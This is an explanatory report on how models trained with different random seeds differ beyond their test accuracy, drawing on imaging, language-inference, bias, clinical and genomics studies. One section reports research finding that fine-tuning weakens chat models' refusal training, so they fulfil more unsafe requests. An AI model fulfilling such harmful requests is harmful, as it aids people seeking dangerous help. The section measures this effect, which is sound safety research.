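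*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* describes a more direct test. The researchers trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, using three architectures, three seeds and X-rays from one of two scanner makers, Philips or IDC. They measured how each classifier's performance changed on real images from the other maker, and compared this with the change under five standard corruptions. Changes in sharpness predicted the real change best, but the correlation was only 0.30. Performance improved on the IDC scanner, which none of the corruption results predicted. The classifiers had been trained on images with altered colors and blur, which may have made them look more robust than they were.

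X-rays that a generative model had redrawn to imitate the other scanner did much better, with a correlation of 0.93. In mammography, the correlation was 0.69, and estimates from the generated images understated how much performance fell. The generative model had trained on images from the target scanners, so this method still requires images from a new device, though it reduces the need for diagnoses to go with them.

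A correlation of 0.93 may suggest that generated images can pick out the most robust of several equally accurate models. The rankings don't support this. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of results that two tests rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways, and here it was 0.49. Suppose that all nine classifiers tested on Philips images got worse and all nine tested on IDC images got better. A test that reproduced only this contrast and ranked the classifiers within each group at random would give

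τ = (9 × 9)/153 ≈ 0.53,

where 153 is the number of pairs among 18 classifiers. The observed value is no higher, so the generated images seem to have predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but not which classifiers it would harm most. In a further experiment that changed scanner and recorded sex together, τ was 0.83. Four perfectly ordered groups would give 0.77 by themselves, so some ability to rank individual classifiers is possible there.

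Standard corruptions have a similar limitation. In D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a network's score on one corruption was a poor predictor of its score on another, so there is no general robustness that a single corruption could measure. Testing on a corruption helps predict performance on a new device mainly to the extent that the device produces the same fault.

Generated images may be more useful for checking whether a model relies on a suspected cue. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), the researchers built ten training sets with progressively stronger links between the view from which an X-ray was taken and fluid around the lungs. They then changed only the view in generated images, which altered 11% of predictions for the model trained without the misleading link and 47% for the one trained with the strongest link.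 The method depends on assumptions about cause and effect that the researchers acknowledge real data probably violate. A developer choosing among equally accurate models for a new scanner still needs labeled images from that scanner.

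## Language tests that defeat shortcuts

A developer who suspects that a language model relies on a shortcut can write sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Testing a model on a new scanner is harder, because the developer needs images from that scanner.

Researchers have studied this most closely in *natural language inference*, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It should answer "entailment" if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The standard training set, MNLI, contains about 393,000 such pairs.

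### Building the test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models trained on MNLI were matching words instead of working out what sentences mean. They described three such shortcuts and built a test set, HANS, on which each one fails.

| Shortcut | Assumption | Pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" |
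| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

In the first pair, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a model that uses lexical overlap answers "entailment". But the doctor's visit to the lawyer doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. To get this right, a model has to use word order to tell who visited whom.

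MNLI's training set contains little evidence against the lexical overlap shortcut. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 support the shortcut and 261 contradict it, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time. The 261 exceptions make up less than 0.07% of the training set. At that rate, MNLI's 9,815 held-out pairs would include six or seven such pairs, too few to affect a model's accuracy noticeably. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could label these correctly with another shortcut.

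A language model that ignores the overlap shortcut and uses word order correctly loses no accuracy on the training distribution, whereas a melanoma classifier that ignores surgical ink does. Language models that rely on the shortcut and those that use word order correctly can therefore both belong to the equally accurate set.

HANS contains 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates. For each shortcut, five templates produce pairs that it labels correctly and five produce pairs that it labels incorrectly. The nouns and verbs make sense in either order, so a model can't reject a swapped sentence just because it sounds absurd. Every verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS treats "contradiction" and "neutral" as a single answer, "non-entailment", so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

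One fine-tuned copy of BERT got 0% of the subject-object swaps right. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made such failures less severe.

### One hundred runs on HANS

McCoy and colleagues then tested their 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT on HANS. On MNLI's held-out pairs, the copies were almost equally accurate (83.6% to 84.8%), and two copies agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. All 100 copies labeled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. On HANS's subject-object swaps, however, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

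The table shows some of the HANS constructions for which "non-entailment" is the right answer.

| Construction | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Extra prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
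| Clause after a word such as "unless" | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |
| Passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Two clauses joined by "or" | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 |

With 1,000 swapped pairs and an average accuracy of 19%, test-set noise would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, far below the observed 17. Every run was right at least 93% of the time when the premise did entail a hypothesis with overlapping words, so the better runs were not simply answering "non-entailment" more often. But even the best run was only modestly better than guessing on swaps, so none had clearly mastered the distinction.

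The runs differed mostly on a few constructions. The standard deviation across runs was 12 points or more for five of the 30 templates and two points or less for 20. An overall score would have hidden most of this variation. The standard deviations for the six main categories, one for each combination of shortcut and correct answer, add up to about 20 points. The standard deviation of the categories' average is therefore at most about 20/6 ≈ 3.3 points, even if the same runs did best in every category.

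Nearly all runs failed on passives in the same way, answering that "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The senators helped the managers". A structural failure would produce scores that are poor and close together, as these were. But all 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so the cause could also be a peculiarity of that one network.

### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that models would vary even more if researchers repeated the pretraining too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters, with five seeds. They then fine-tuned each network on MNLI with 20 seeds, giving 100 models. Accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% on held-out pairs from the same genres of text as the training data, and from 83.8% to 84.7% on pairs from other genres.

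The researchers tested all 100 models on HANS and on a suite of stress tests that Naik and colleagues published in 2018. Some tests in the suite add spelling errors or empty phrases such as "and true is true" to ordinary sentence pairs, and others test antonyms or reasoning about numbers. On most of these tests, scores varied far more than on the ordinary data, and accuracy on that data usually predicted them only weakly. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated with each other, so a model that did well on HANS had no general advantage on the others.

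To find out whether the pretraining seed mattered, D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation between the five pretrained networks with the variation among the 20 models fine-tuned from each. With m fine-tuning runs per pretrained network,

F = m × (variance of the networks' average scores) / (average variance among runs from one network).

If the pretraining seed had no effect, F would be close to 1. A large F doesn't mean that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning, because F also grows with m. A standard estimate of the share of variance that comes from the pretraining seed is

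(F − 1) / (F − 1 + m).

The last column of the table applies this formula, with m = 20, to the published F values. The antonym, negation and spelling tests use text from the same genres as the training data.

| Test | F | Estimated share of variance from pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, same genres | 1.71 | 3% |
| Ordinary pairs, other genres | 20.18 | 49% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% |
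| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% |
| Antonyms | 15.46 | 42% |
| Added negation | 19.62 | 48% |
| Spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% |

The pretraining seed thus affected results on every stress test in the table, but most of the variation on HANS came from fine-tuning. F doesn't measure the size of the variation. It is 20.18 for ordinary pairs from other genres, even though all 100 accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. The shares are rough because there were only five pretrained networks, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that the data probably don't meet the assumptions of a formal F-test.

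Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 BERT networks, the MultiBERTs, with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. On MNLI, two fine-tuned models agreed on 93.6% of examples if they shared a pretraining seed and 90.1% if they didn't. On the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail, agreement fell to 88.3% and 81.9% respectively, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

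A new pretraining seed increased disagreement by about 55% on both datasets, from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS. Sellam and colleagues emphasize that the absolute increase was larger on HANS, at 6.4 points compared with 3.5, but changing the fine-tuning seed also caused more disagreement on HANS than on MNLI.

Sellam and colleagues also trained systems to identify which person a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly their errors correlated with the actual gender balance of occupations. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, while accuracy stayed near 63%. In this test, most of the variation came from pretraining. One likely reason is that these systems kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, so later training could do little to change what BERT had learned.

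### Models that generate text

BERT was designed to fill in missing words, but current chatbots generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To study this second kind of model, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs in *PolyPythias*, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the pipeline shuffled and combined documents.

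Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was largely stable across seeds, but individual answers varied. On two sets of science questions, κ between the answers of different runs was about 0.5, which corresponds to different answers on about 37% of questions if four answers are equally common. Such disagreement isn't surprising in small models that get many questions wrong, and it doesn't show how the runs would differ on a test like HANS.

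Two of the ten largest models did clearly worse than the rest after sudden jumps in their training loss. They are failed runs rather than examples of underspecification, because they would fall outside a set of equally accurate models. Van der Wal and colleagues could predict the poor final scores from statistics of the models' weights, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when stopping a bad run would save little computation.

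Larger models may agree with each other more than smaller ones do. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assigned to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Early in training, the models quickly became more alike and then diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. Average similarity can therefore hide differences on the less common words that a specialized task may depend on.

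In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found that small models trained on synthetic data can make similar predictions after pretraining but behave differently after fine-tuning.

### Safety after fine-tuning

Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and calculated a harmfulness score, the share of requests that the model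 fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

In the most extreme case, the same Llama pipeline could produce a model with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Part of this gap may come from randomness in how the models generate text, because Fraser and colleagues report it while discussing tests at a *temperature* of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, so differences between the models' scores come from training. At 0.7, a more realistic setting, the same model can refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time, so random token choices also contribute to the differences.

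A developer can separate the two by testing every model several times at the same temperature. If each model's score is an average over r tests,

variance between models' average scores = (variance from training) + (variance from text generation)/r.

Repeating a test on one model gives an estimate of how much its scores vary because of text generation. Fraser and colleagues repeated the test five times on some models and found that scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones.

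Chance could also explain some of the nine-point gap, because the scores come from only 440 requests. If five models were equally harmful, with an average score near 0.78, noise would produce an average gap of at most about 4.6 points between the highest and lowest scores. A nine-point gap would arise about 1% of the time, but Fraser and colleagues picked this one out as the most extreme of 40 possible comparisons (two models, two datasets, five stages of training and two temperatures). The noise estimate is an upper limit, though, and will be too high if most requests get the same response from every model.

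The direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size. In every combination, fine-tuning substantially increased the harmfulness of the Llama and Mistral models. A researcher can therefore detect this damage with few runs, but could easily misjudge whether a safety measure that lowers the score by a few points works. The study didn't report how well the models did on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show that the safer and more harmful versions were equally useful.

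In the same experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, the fine-tuned versions were instead safer than the original on average, though scores again varied widely between seeds. OpenAI's fine-tuning service ran its own safety checks, and outsiders can't tell how these affected the models.

### The cost of repetition at larger scale

One of Sellam and colleagues' pretraining runs took 4.5 days on 16 specialized processors, even with the smaller version of BERT. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less computation, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because of the computation required. Some recent work still uses older models. For example, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that both scores and individual predictions varied across five seeds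 of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT from 2019.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes the largest models in these pretraining comparisons, ten models with seven billion parameters, each trained on about 200 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that these models were not public, which prevents other researchers from running stress tests on them.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a short first stage of training on synthetic data improves a three-billion-parameter language model, using three seeds. For every category of ordinary task, the direction of the effect was the same with all three. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the scores of models without the extra stage varied by 1.6 points. With only one seed, the researchers could have concluded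 that the method helped grammar or harmed it, depending on the seed. They ran most of their other configurations only once because of the cost.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek by training a small set of added weights. It repeated only this fine-tuning, using three seeds with the same data and settings. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but their accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The largest effect of any change to the data or training method was 6.3 points. The difference between two single runs of an unchanged pipeline would have a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2 ≈ 6.2 points, so even that effect could easily be due to the seed. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of accuracy is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Because their accuracy varied, these versions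 don't form an equally accurate set.

| Study | Parameters | Repeated stage | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 110 million | Fine-tuning | 100 |
| Sellam and colleagues | 110 million | Both | 25 for pretraining, 5 for fine-tuning each |
| D'Amour and colleagues | 340 million | Both | 5 for pretraining, 20 for fine-tuning each |
| Van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | Pretraining | 10 per size |
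| Fraser and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion | Fine-tuning | 5 per combination |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* | 3 billion | Pretraining | 3 |
| *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* | 7 billion | Pretraining | 10 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 35 billion | Fine-tuning | 3 |

The detailed evidence on shortcuts comes from models with a few hundred million parameters at most. Current models may handle subject-object swaps easily, so these HANS scores can't be used to estimate how often current models make that mistake. It is unknown whether different pretraining seeds lead to comparable differences between current models on harder tests.

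## Changing one detail of an input in text and patient records

Unlike HANS, a contrastive test doesn't always require knowing the correct answers. If changing one detail of an input shouldn't affect the output, the developer can check whether it does.

### Building and scoring matched pairs

The developer begins with a base input, such as a sentence or a patient's record, and makes an edit with a known correct effect on the output. Some edits should leave the output alone, such as changing "he" to "she" when the rest of the sentence makes clear who the pronoun refers to. Others should move the output in a known direction. *Vital Trace* (2026), a study of models that follow patients' risks over time, uses edits that imitate recovery. For example, if a patient's mean arterial pressure is below 65, the test sets it to 75. The score is the share of these edits that lower the predicted risk.

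The developer then runs every model in the equally accurate set on both versions of each input. Let d(x) be a model's decision on input x, with 1 for an alert and 0 for no alert, and let xᵢ′ be the edited version of xᵢ. Over n pairs,

flip rate = (number of pairs with d(xᵢ) ≠ d(xᵢ′)) / n = u + v,

where u is the share of pairs in which the edit adds an alert and v is the share in which it removes one. The overall alert rate changes by only u − v. If an edit adds alerts for 6% of patients and removes them for another 6%, the alert rate stays the same although 12% of decisions have changed.

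Averaging over models can hide opposite responses too. If an edit raises the predicted risk by five points in one model and lowers it by five in another, the average response is zero. The developer should therefore score each model separately and keep the result for every pair.

The flip rate doesn't count changes in probability that leave the model's answer the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the gender in 4,472 short biographies and asked the language model Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The answers flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a neutral rewording. But making a biography female cut the model's odds of "professor" by about 40% on average. The model usually gave one answer such a high probability that this shift rarely changed the answer. A developer with access to the probabilities should therefore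 record how much each one changes, as well as whether the answer flips.

### Occupations and gender

D'Amour and colleagues used contrastive tests to measure how far language models link occupations with gender. They started from the same five pretrained BERT networks as in their inference experiment and fine-tuned each one 20 times to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. For each occupation, they calculated a difference between two scores:

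similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking").

A model that doesn't associate doctors with either gender should give a difference of about zero. In a made-up example, a model that scores the first pair at 2.9 and the second at 3.4 gives a difference of −0.5, which means it treats "doctor" as closer to "man".

The researchers correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States, because averaging them over all occupations could hide a stereotype. A model with −0.5 for doctors and +0.5 for nurses would average zero despite following the stereotype in both cases.

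They also fine-tuned the networks to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Each test sentence mentioned two people, one of them by occupation, and the wording made clear which one the pronoun meant. The researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the probability of choosing the person named by occupation.

| Task | Ordinary performance | Correlation with women's share of occupations |
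|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronoun resolution | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | 0.26 to 0.51 |

For pronouns, the range is about as wide as the 0.31 to 0.55 that an earlier study found across different types of model. Ordinary performance predicted the gender correlation poorly, with Spearman correlations of 0.21 for similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. The F values for the gender correlation, 9.66 and 7.91, imply that the pretraining seed accounted for roughly 30% and 26% of its variance, so most of the variation arose in fine-tuning.

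These correlations measure how consistently a model's responses follow the employment figures, not how large the responses are, so a model with tiny differences in exactly the right order would have a correlation near 1. D'Amour and colleagues also looked at the similarity scores of 20 models fine-tuned from one pretrained network. The main pattern of disagreement among the models, which accounted for 22% of the variation, partly followed gender stereotypes. Models at one extreme gave low similarity to pairs such as "man" with "nurse" and "woman" with "carpenter", while models at the other extreme did not.

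Some associations hardly depend on the seed. In a related experiment, the same researchers trained 20 sets of word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. All 20 scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on word analogies, and all showed strong gender associations. The statistical significance of associations with race, however, often depended on the seed.

Differences between separately developed models are harder to interpret. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which score the answers of other language models, and found that their gender biases didn't all run in the same direction. The study suggests that gender preference is largely specific to each training run. But the models were different systems trained on only partly overlapping data, so the result can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the pipeline. *Rewriting History*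 (2025) is better designed to separate the two. It changes how often pronouns and professions appear together in a language model's training data, and reports the effect on 783 matched sentence pairs as a mean and standard deviation over three runs.

### Stereotypes before fine-tuning

StereoSet tests pretrained language models directly. Each item offers three ways to complete a text: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. The benchmark's single score combines how often a model scores the meaningful options above the nonsensical one with how evenly it favors the other two.

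D'Amour and colleagues ran StereoSet on their five BERT networks, which differed only in pretraining seed. The combined score varied by 3.35 points, more than it did across the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data. The five networks varied less in their ability to reject nonsense than in their preference for stereotypes, which would be expected if the training task constrains that ability more than the preference. Scores for separate categories, such as religion, varied more than overall scores, but scores for smaller categories are also noisier.

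In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with ten 410-million-parameter PolyPythias models, using StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar set of matched sentences. The share of items on which a model preferred the stereotype varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.84 points on StereoSet and 1.21 on CrowS-Pairs. For stereotypes about physical appearance, however, the range across seeds was 19.4 points, compared with 3.9 for CrowS-Pairs as a whole.

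Much of that wider range could be noise. The published percentages imply that the physical-appearance category has only 72 sentence pairs, so 19.4 points is a difference of 14 pairs. If two runs typically disagreed on 30% of the pairs, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of

√[0.30/(2 × 72)] ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points, and the observed figure was 5.9. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, likewise attribute the large variance in their own gender-bias scores to unreliable benchmarks.

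The ten models also include van der Wal and colleagues' two failed runs, which had the lowest overall scores on CrowS-Pairs. Leaving them out cuts the range from 3.9 to 2.0 points. Yahia and colleagues found that preference for stereotypes rises with general language ability during training, which may explain why the failed runs scored low.

Other recent tests have also found modest seed effects. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether language models assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Across 3,264 combinations of grammatical feature and training setup, results were mostly stable over three seeds, and the few features that varied more between seeds tended to be ones the models had learned poorly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reports moderate variation across three fine-tuning seeds in tests of human-like cognitive biases, slightly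 more than on a general-knowledge test.

### Moving the clock in a kidney-injury model

Acute kidney injury is a common complication in hospital patients, and early treatment can improve the outcome. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a published model that estimates a patient's risk of developing the condition within the next 48 hours and updates the estimate every six hours. They used data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

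The model is a recurrent network, which reads a record one time step after another. The researchers trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit. Their normalized precision-recall scores ranged from 34.59 to 36.61. This score summarizes the trade-off between detecting more cases and raising fewer false alarms, adjusted for how common the condition is.

The researchers wanted to know how far the models relied on hospital routine. Doctors diagnose the injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning along with many other tests, while patients who need closer monitoring also have it measured at other times, often with fewer other tests. The injury is about equally common at all hours, but among times when creatinine is measured, its prevalence is 5% to 6% before noon and about 9% after. A model that learned this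 pattern could mislead doctors at a hospital with a different schedule.

One edit shifted all the times in a patient's record by a fixed amount. A further edit also removed every blood test except creatinine and the six others in a basic panel. Within each six-hour window of the day, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.1 to 1.2 points on the original records, 1.4 to 1.6 after the time shift and 1.6 to 2.0 after both edits. (The range of 34.59 to 36.61 for all hours together is wider than any of these gaps, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for separate windows.)

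Much of the gap was between models with different types of recurrent unit. The five models with LSTM units differed only in their seeds, and their overall scores after both edits ranged only from 34.76 to 35.21. But the edits changed the individual decisions of two of these five models in very different ways.

| Decisions changed by both edits | First model | Second model | Changed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
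| Early morning moved to afternoon, alert removed | 1,400 | 1,206 | 423 |
| Early morning moved to afternoon, alert added | 394 | 764 | 103 |
| All combinations of original and new time | 19,920 | 20,934 | 6,882 |

The bottom row adds up the published counts for all 16 combinations of time windows. The two models' totals differ by 5%, but only 20% of the changes that occurred in either model occurred in both. When the edit moved early-morning records to the afternoon, the first model lost a net 1,006 alerts and the second lost 442, although slightly more of the second model's decisions changed.

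Removing tests seems to have had more effect than shifting the time. The first model still changed 1,668 early-morning decisions when the shifted time fell in the same window as the original, compared with 1,794 when the time was shifted to the afternoon.

The flip rates are low, at 0.5% to 0.6% of the roughly 333,000 early-morning timepoints with a creatinine measurement. Most patients' predicted risks are probably far from the alert threshold, so even a large relative change doesn't affect the decision. This also makes the small overlap harder to interpret. Two models could be equally sensitive to the time of day and still change decisions for different patients, because different patients were close to each model's threshold. The predicted risks are more direct evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues found that the edits changed them far more in the second model than in the first.

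### Edits that change more than intended

A contrastive test can mislead if the edited input would never occur in practice, or if the edit changes the correct answer. D'Amour and colleagues concede that the time of day and the accompanying tests reflect more than hospital routine. Kidney function varies over the day, and the results of other blood tests reflect the patient's health. A change in predicted risk is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

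This makes it hard to say which model is wrong, but comparing models trained with different seeds can still be informative. If two models agree on the original record but disagree on the edited one, at most one of them can be right about the edited patient. The training data and the ordinary test did not determine which response the pipeline would produce. Unrealistic edits are a more serious problem, because disagreement about records that no hospital would create may not matter in practice. A record with only the basic panel is realistic, since doctors often order that panel alone, but a full set of routine morning tests recorded late in the evening is less realistic.

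D'Amour and colleagues also trained an LSTM model without the timestamps. It scored 36.8, slightly above the range of the other 15 models, so removing explicit times need not reduce accuracy on ordinary tests. This suggests that developers could constrain how a model uses timing with little loss of accuracy. However, a small classifier attached to the network could still identify which of four windows of the day a record came from with 85% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Other parts of the record evidently reveal the time, so the model could still have relied on hospital routine. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they don't report how this model responded to the edits.

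In text, even a harmless edit can change a model's answer. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The two rates are so close that nearly all of the apparent gender effect may be general sensitivity to wording.

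They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words, because larger rewordings cause more flips. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of medical advice this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of the five involved gender. A paraphrase can also alter the meaning slightly, which would make real effects harder to detect, so a null result doesn't prove that a model ignores gender.

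Developers can't safely leave the editing to a language model either. *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested whether six models could make a small, medically plausible change to each of 150 questions that would shift the answer to a specified alternative. Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In more than half of the failures, the edit was plausible but didn't change the answer as required, and in about a quarter it was too drastic. A test built from such edits would count many correct responses as errors unless a clinician checked the edits first.

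Recent clinical studies tend to vary either the input or the training run. Yang and colleagues edited inputs to models each trained once. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrains clinical models and measures how often a patient's recommendation changes, without changing the patient's record. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that small variations in training can change predictions for individual patients when overall performance is statistically indistinguishable.

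To combine the two approaches, a developer can give every retrained model the original records, the records with the edit of interest and the records with a neutral edit of similar size. For each model,

excess flip rate = (flip rate after the edit of interest) − (flip rate after the neutral edit).

If the excess varies between models by more than test-set noise would explain, the seed affects how a model responds to that detail. If the two flip rates rise and fall together across models while the excess stays about the same, some models are more sensitive to any change in their input.

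## Repeated training runs of models that read DNA

Replacing one letter of a DNA sequence is also a contrastive edit. In genomics, though, researchers are often interested in the model's response itself, because it estimates the effect of a genetic variant.

A *sequence-to-activity model* takes a stretch of DNA letters and predicts what laboratory experiments would measure along it, such as which proteins bind there or how active a nearby gene is. Nearly all such models learn from the *reference genome*, a standard human sequence that lacks the variation between people. To estimate the effect of a variant, researchers apply the model f to two sequences and subtract:

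predicted effect = f(sequence with the variant) − f(reference sequence).

### Subtracting two accurate predictions

Suppose one training run predicts an activity of 100 for the reference sequence and 102 for the variant, while another predicts 101 and 99. Their predictions differ by about 1% for the reference and 3% for the variant, but the first run predicts that the variant raises activity by 2, and the second predicts that it lowers activity by 2.

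Errors that affect both sequences equally cancel out in the subtraction, but the remaining errors don't. Let σ be the between-run standard deviation of each prediction, and ρ the correlation between the two predictions across runs. The standard deviation of the predicted effect is then

σ√[2(1 − ρ)].

With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, this is about 0.9. If the average predicted effect is +1 and the runs' predictions follow a bell curve, about 13% of runs will predict a decrease. Five runs will all predict the same direction about half the time.

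The ordinary test can easily miss this problem. It compares regions of the genome whose activity may range from almost zero to several hundred, so an error of 1 or 2 hardly changes the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

### Five runs of Basenji2

Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, trained the network Basenji2 five times. Basenji2 reads 131,072 DNA letters at once and predicts 5,313 *tracks*, each representing one kind of measurement in one kind of cell or tissue. The runs used the same data and settings and differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights, the sampling of training examples and dropout. All five performed similarly on held-out parts of the reference genome, where the predictions of two runs had a median correlation above 0.9 for every type of measurement.

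For a variant, let p be the share of the M runs that predict an increase:

p = (1/M) × (number of runs with a predicted effect above zero).

Bajwa and colleagues call the runs *consistent* if p is 0 or 1, and *inconsistent* otherwise. Where experiments show the true direction, consistent predictions are either consistently correct or consistently incorrect. For reference DNA, which involves no edit, they checked whether all five runs agreed on which sites are *peaks*, or sites with unusually high activity.

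| Test | Consistently correct | Inconsistent | Consistently incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak or no peak, all held-out reference DNA | over 80% | under 10% | under 20% |
| Peaks at the starts of genes | about 60% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Direction of a variant's effect, gene-activity tracks | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Direction of a variant's effect, DNA-accessibility tracks | 32% | 43% | 25% |

The top row looks good partly because peaks make up only a small part of the genome. At sites where experiments found a peak, about 20% of predictions were inconsistent, and all five runs missed a large share of the remaining peaks.

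The researchers also inserted *motifs*, short patterns that particular proteins bind to, into 100 background sequences at four distances from the start of a gene, and averaged the results across the sequences. For almost every type of measurement and distance, the runs disagreed more often about the effect of changing one letter of a motif than about the effect of the motif itself. Disagreement generally grew with distance from the gene. The researchers had chosen letter changes likely to disrupt binding, and milder changes gave less consistent predictions, so these results may understate the disagreement.

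The variants in the table come from studies of human tissue and probably alter a gene's activity. The published counts for the 13 tissues add up to 8,545 combinations of variant and tissue, so the 55% has little sampling error. But a variant counts as inconsistent if even one of the five runs differs from the rest. When the runs split four to one, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, and when they split three to two, 6 do. The average disagreement rate between two runs was therefore between 22% and 33%. Five runs with random predictions would have a disagreement rate of 50% and be inconsistent on 94% of variants.

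Inconsistent variants tended to have smaller predicted effects, as expected from the calculation above, but they made up at least 40% of variants in every category of regulatory region.

Finally, Bajwa and colleagues tested the runs on the genomes of 421 people whose gene activity other researchers had measured. For each of 3,259 genes, they correlated predicted with measured activity across these people. A positive correlation means the model tends to rank people in the right order. For 2,181 genes (67%), the correlation was positive in some runs and negative in others. A correlation close to zero can easily change sign, but for many genes, two runs had correlations of similar size and opposite sign.

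To find out why, Bajwa and colleagues compared the 100 most uncertain genes with 100 of the least uncertain. In each run, between one and six variants explained most of the variation in a gene's predicted activity. For the uncertain genes, these variants often differed between runs. Even when several runs relied on the same variant, they were more likely to disagree about the direction of its effect than they were for the less uncertain genes. Earlier work had found that models with different architectures disagree about direction in personal genomes. The new results suggest that reruns of a single architecture would have produced much of that disagreement.

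Combining the five runs hardly helped. For variants, a majority vote was slightly better than a single run in 10 of 13 tissues with the gene-activity tracks and in 5 of 13 with the accessibility tracks.

### Which features look important

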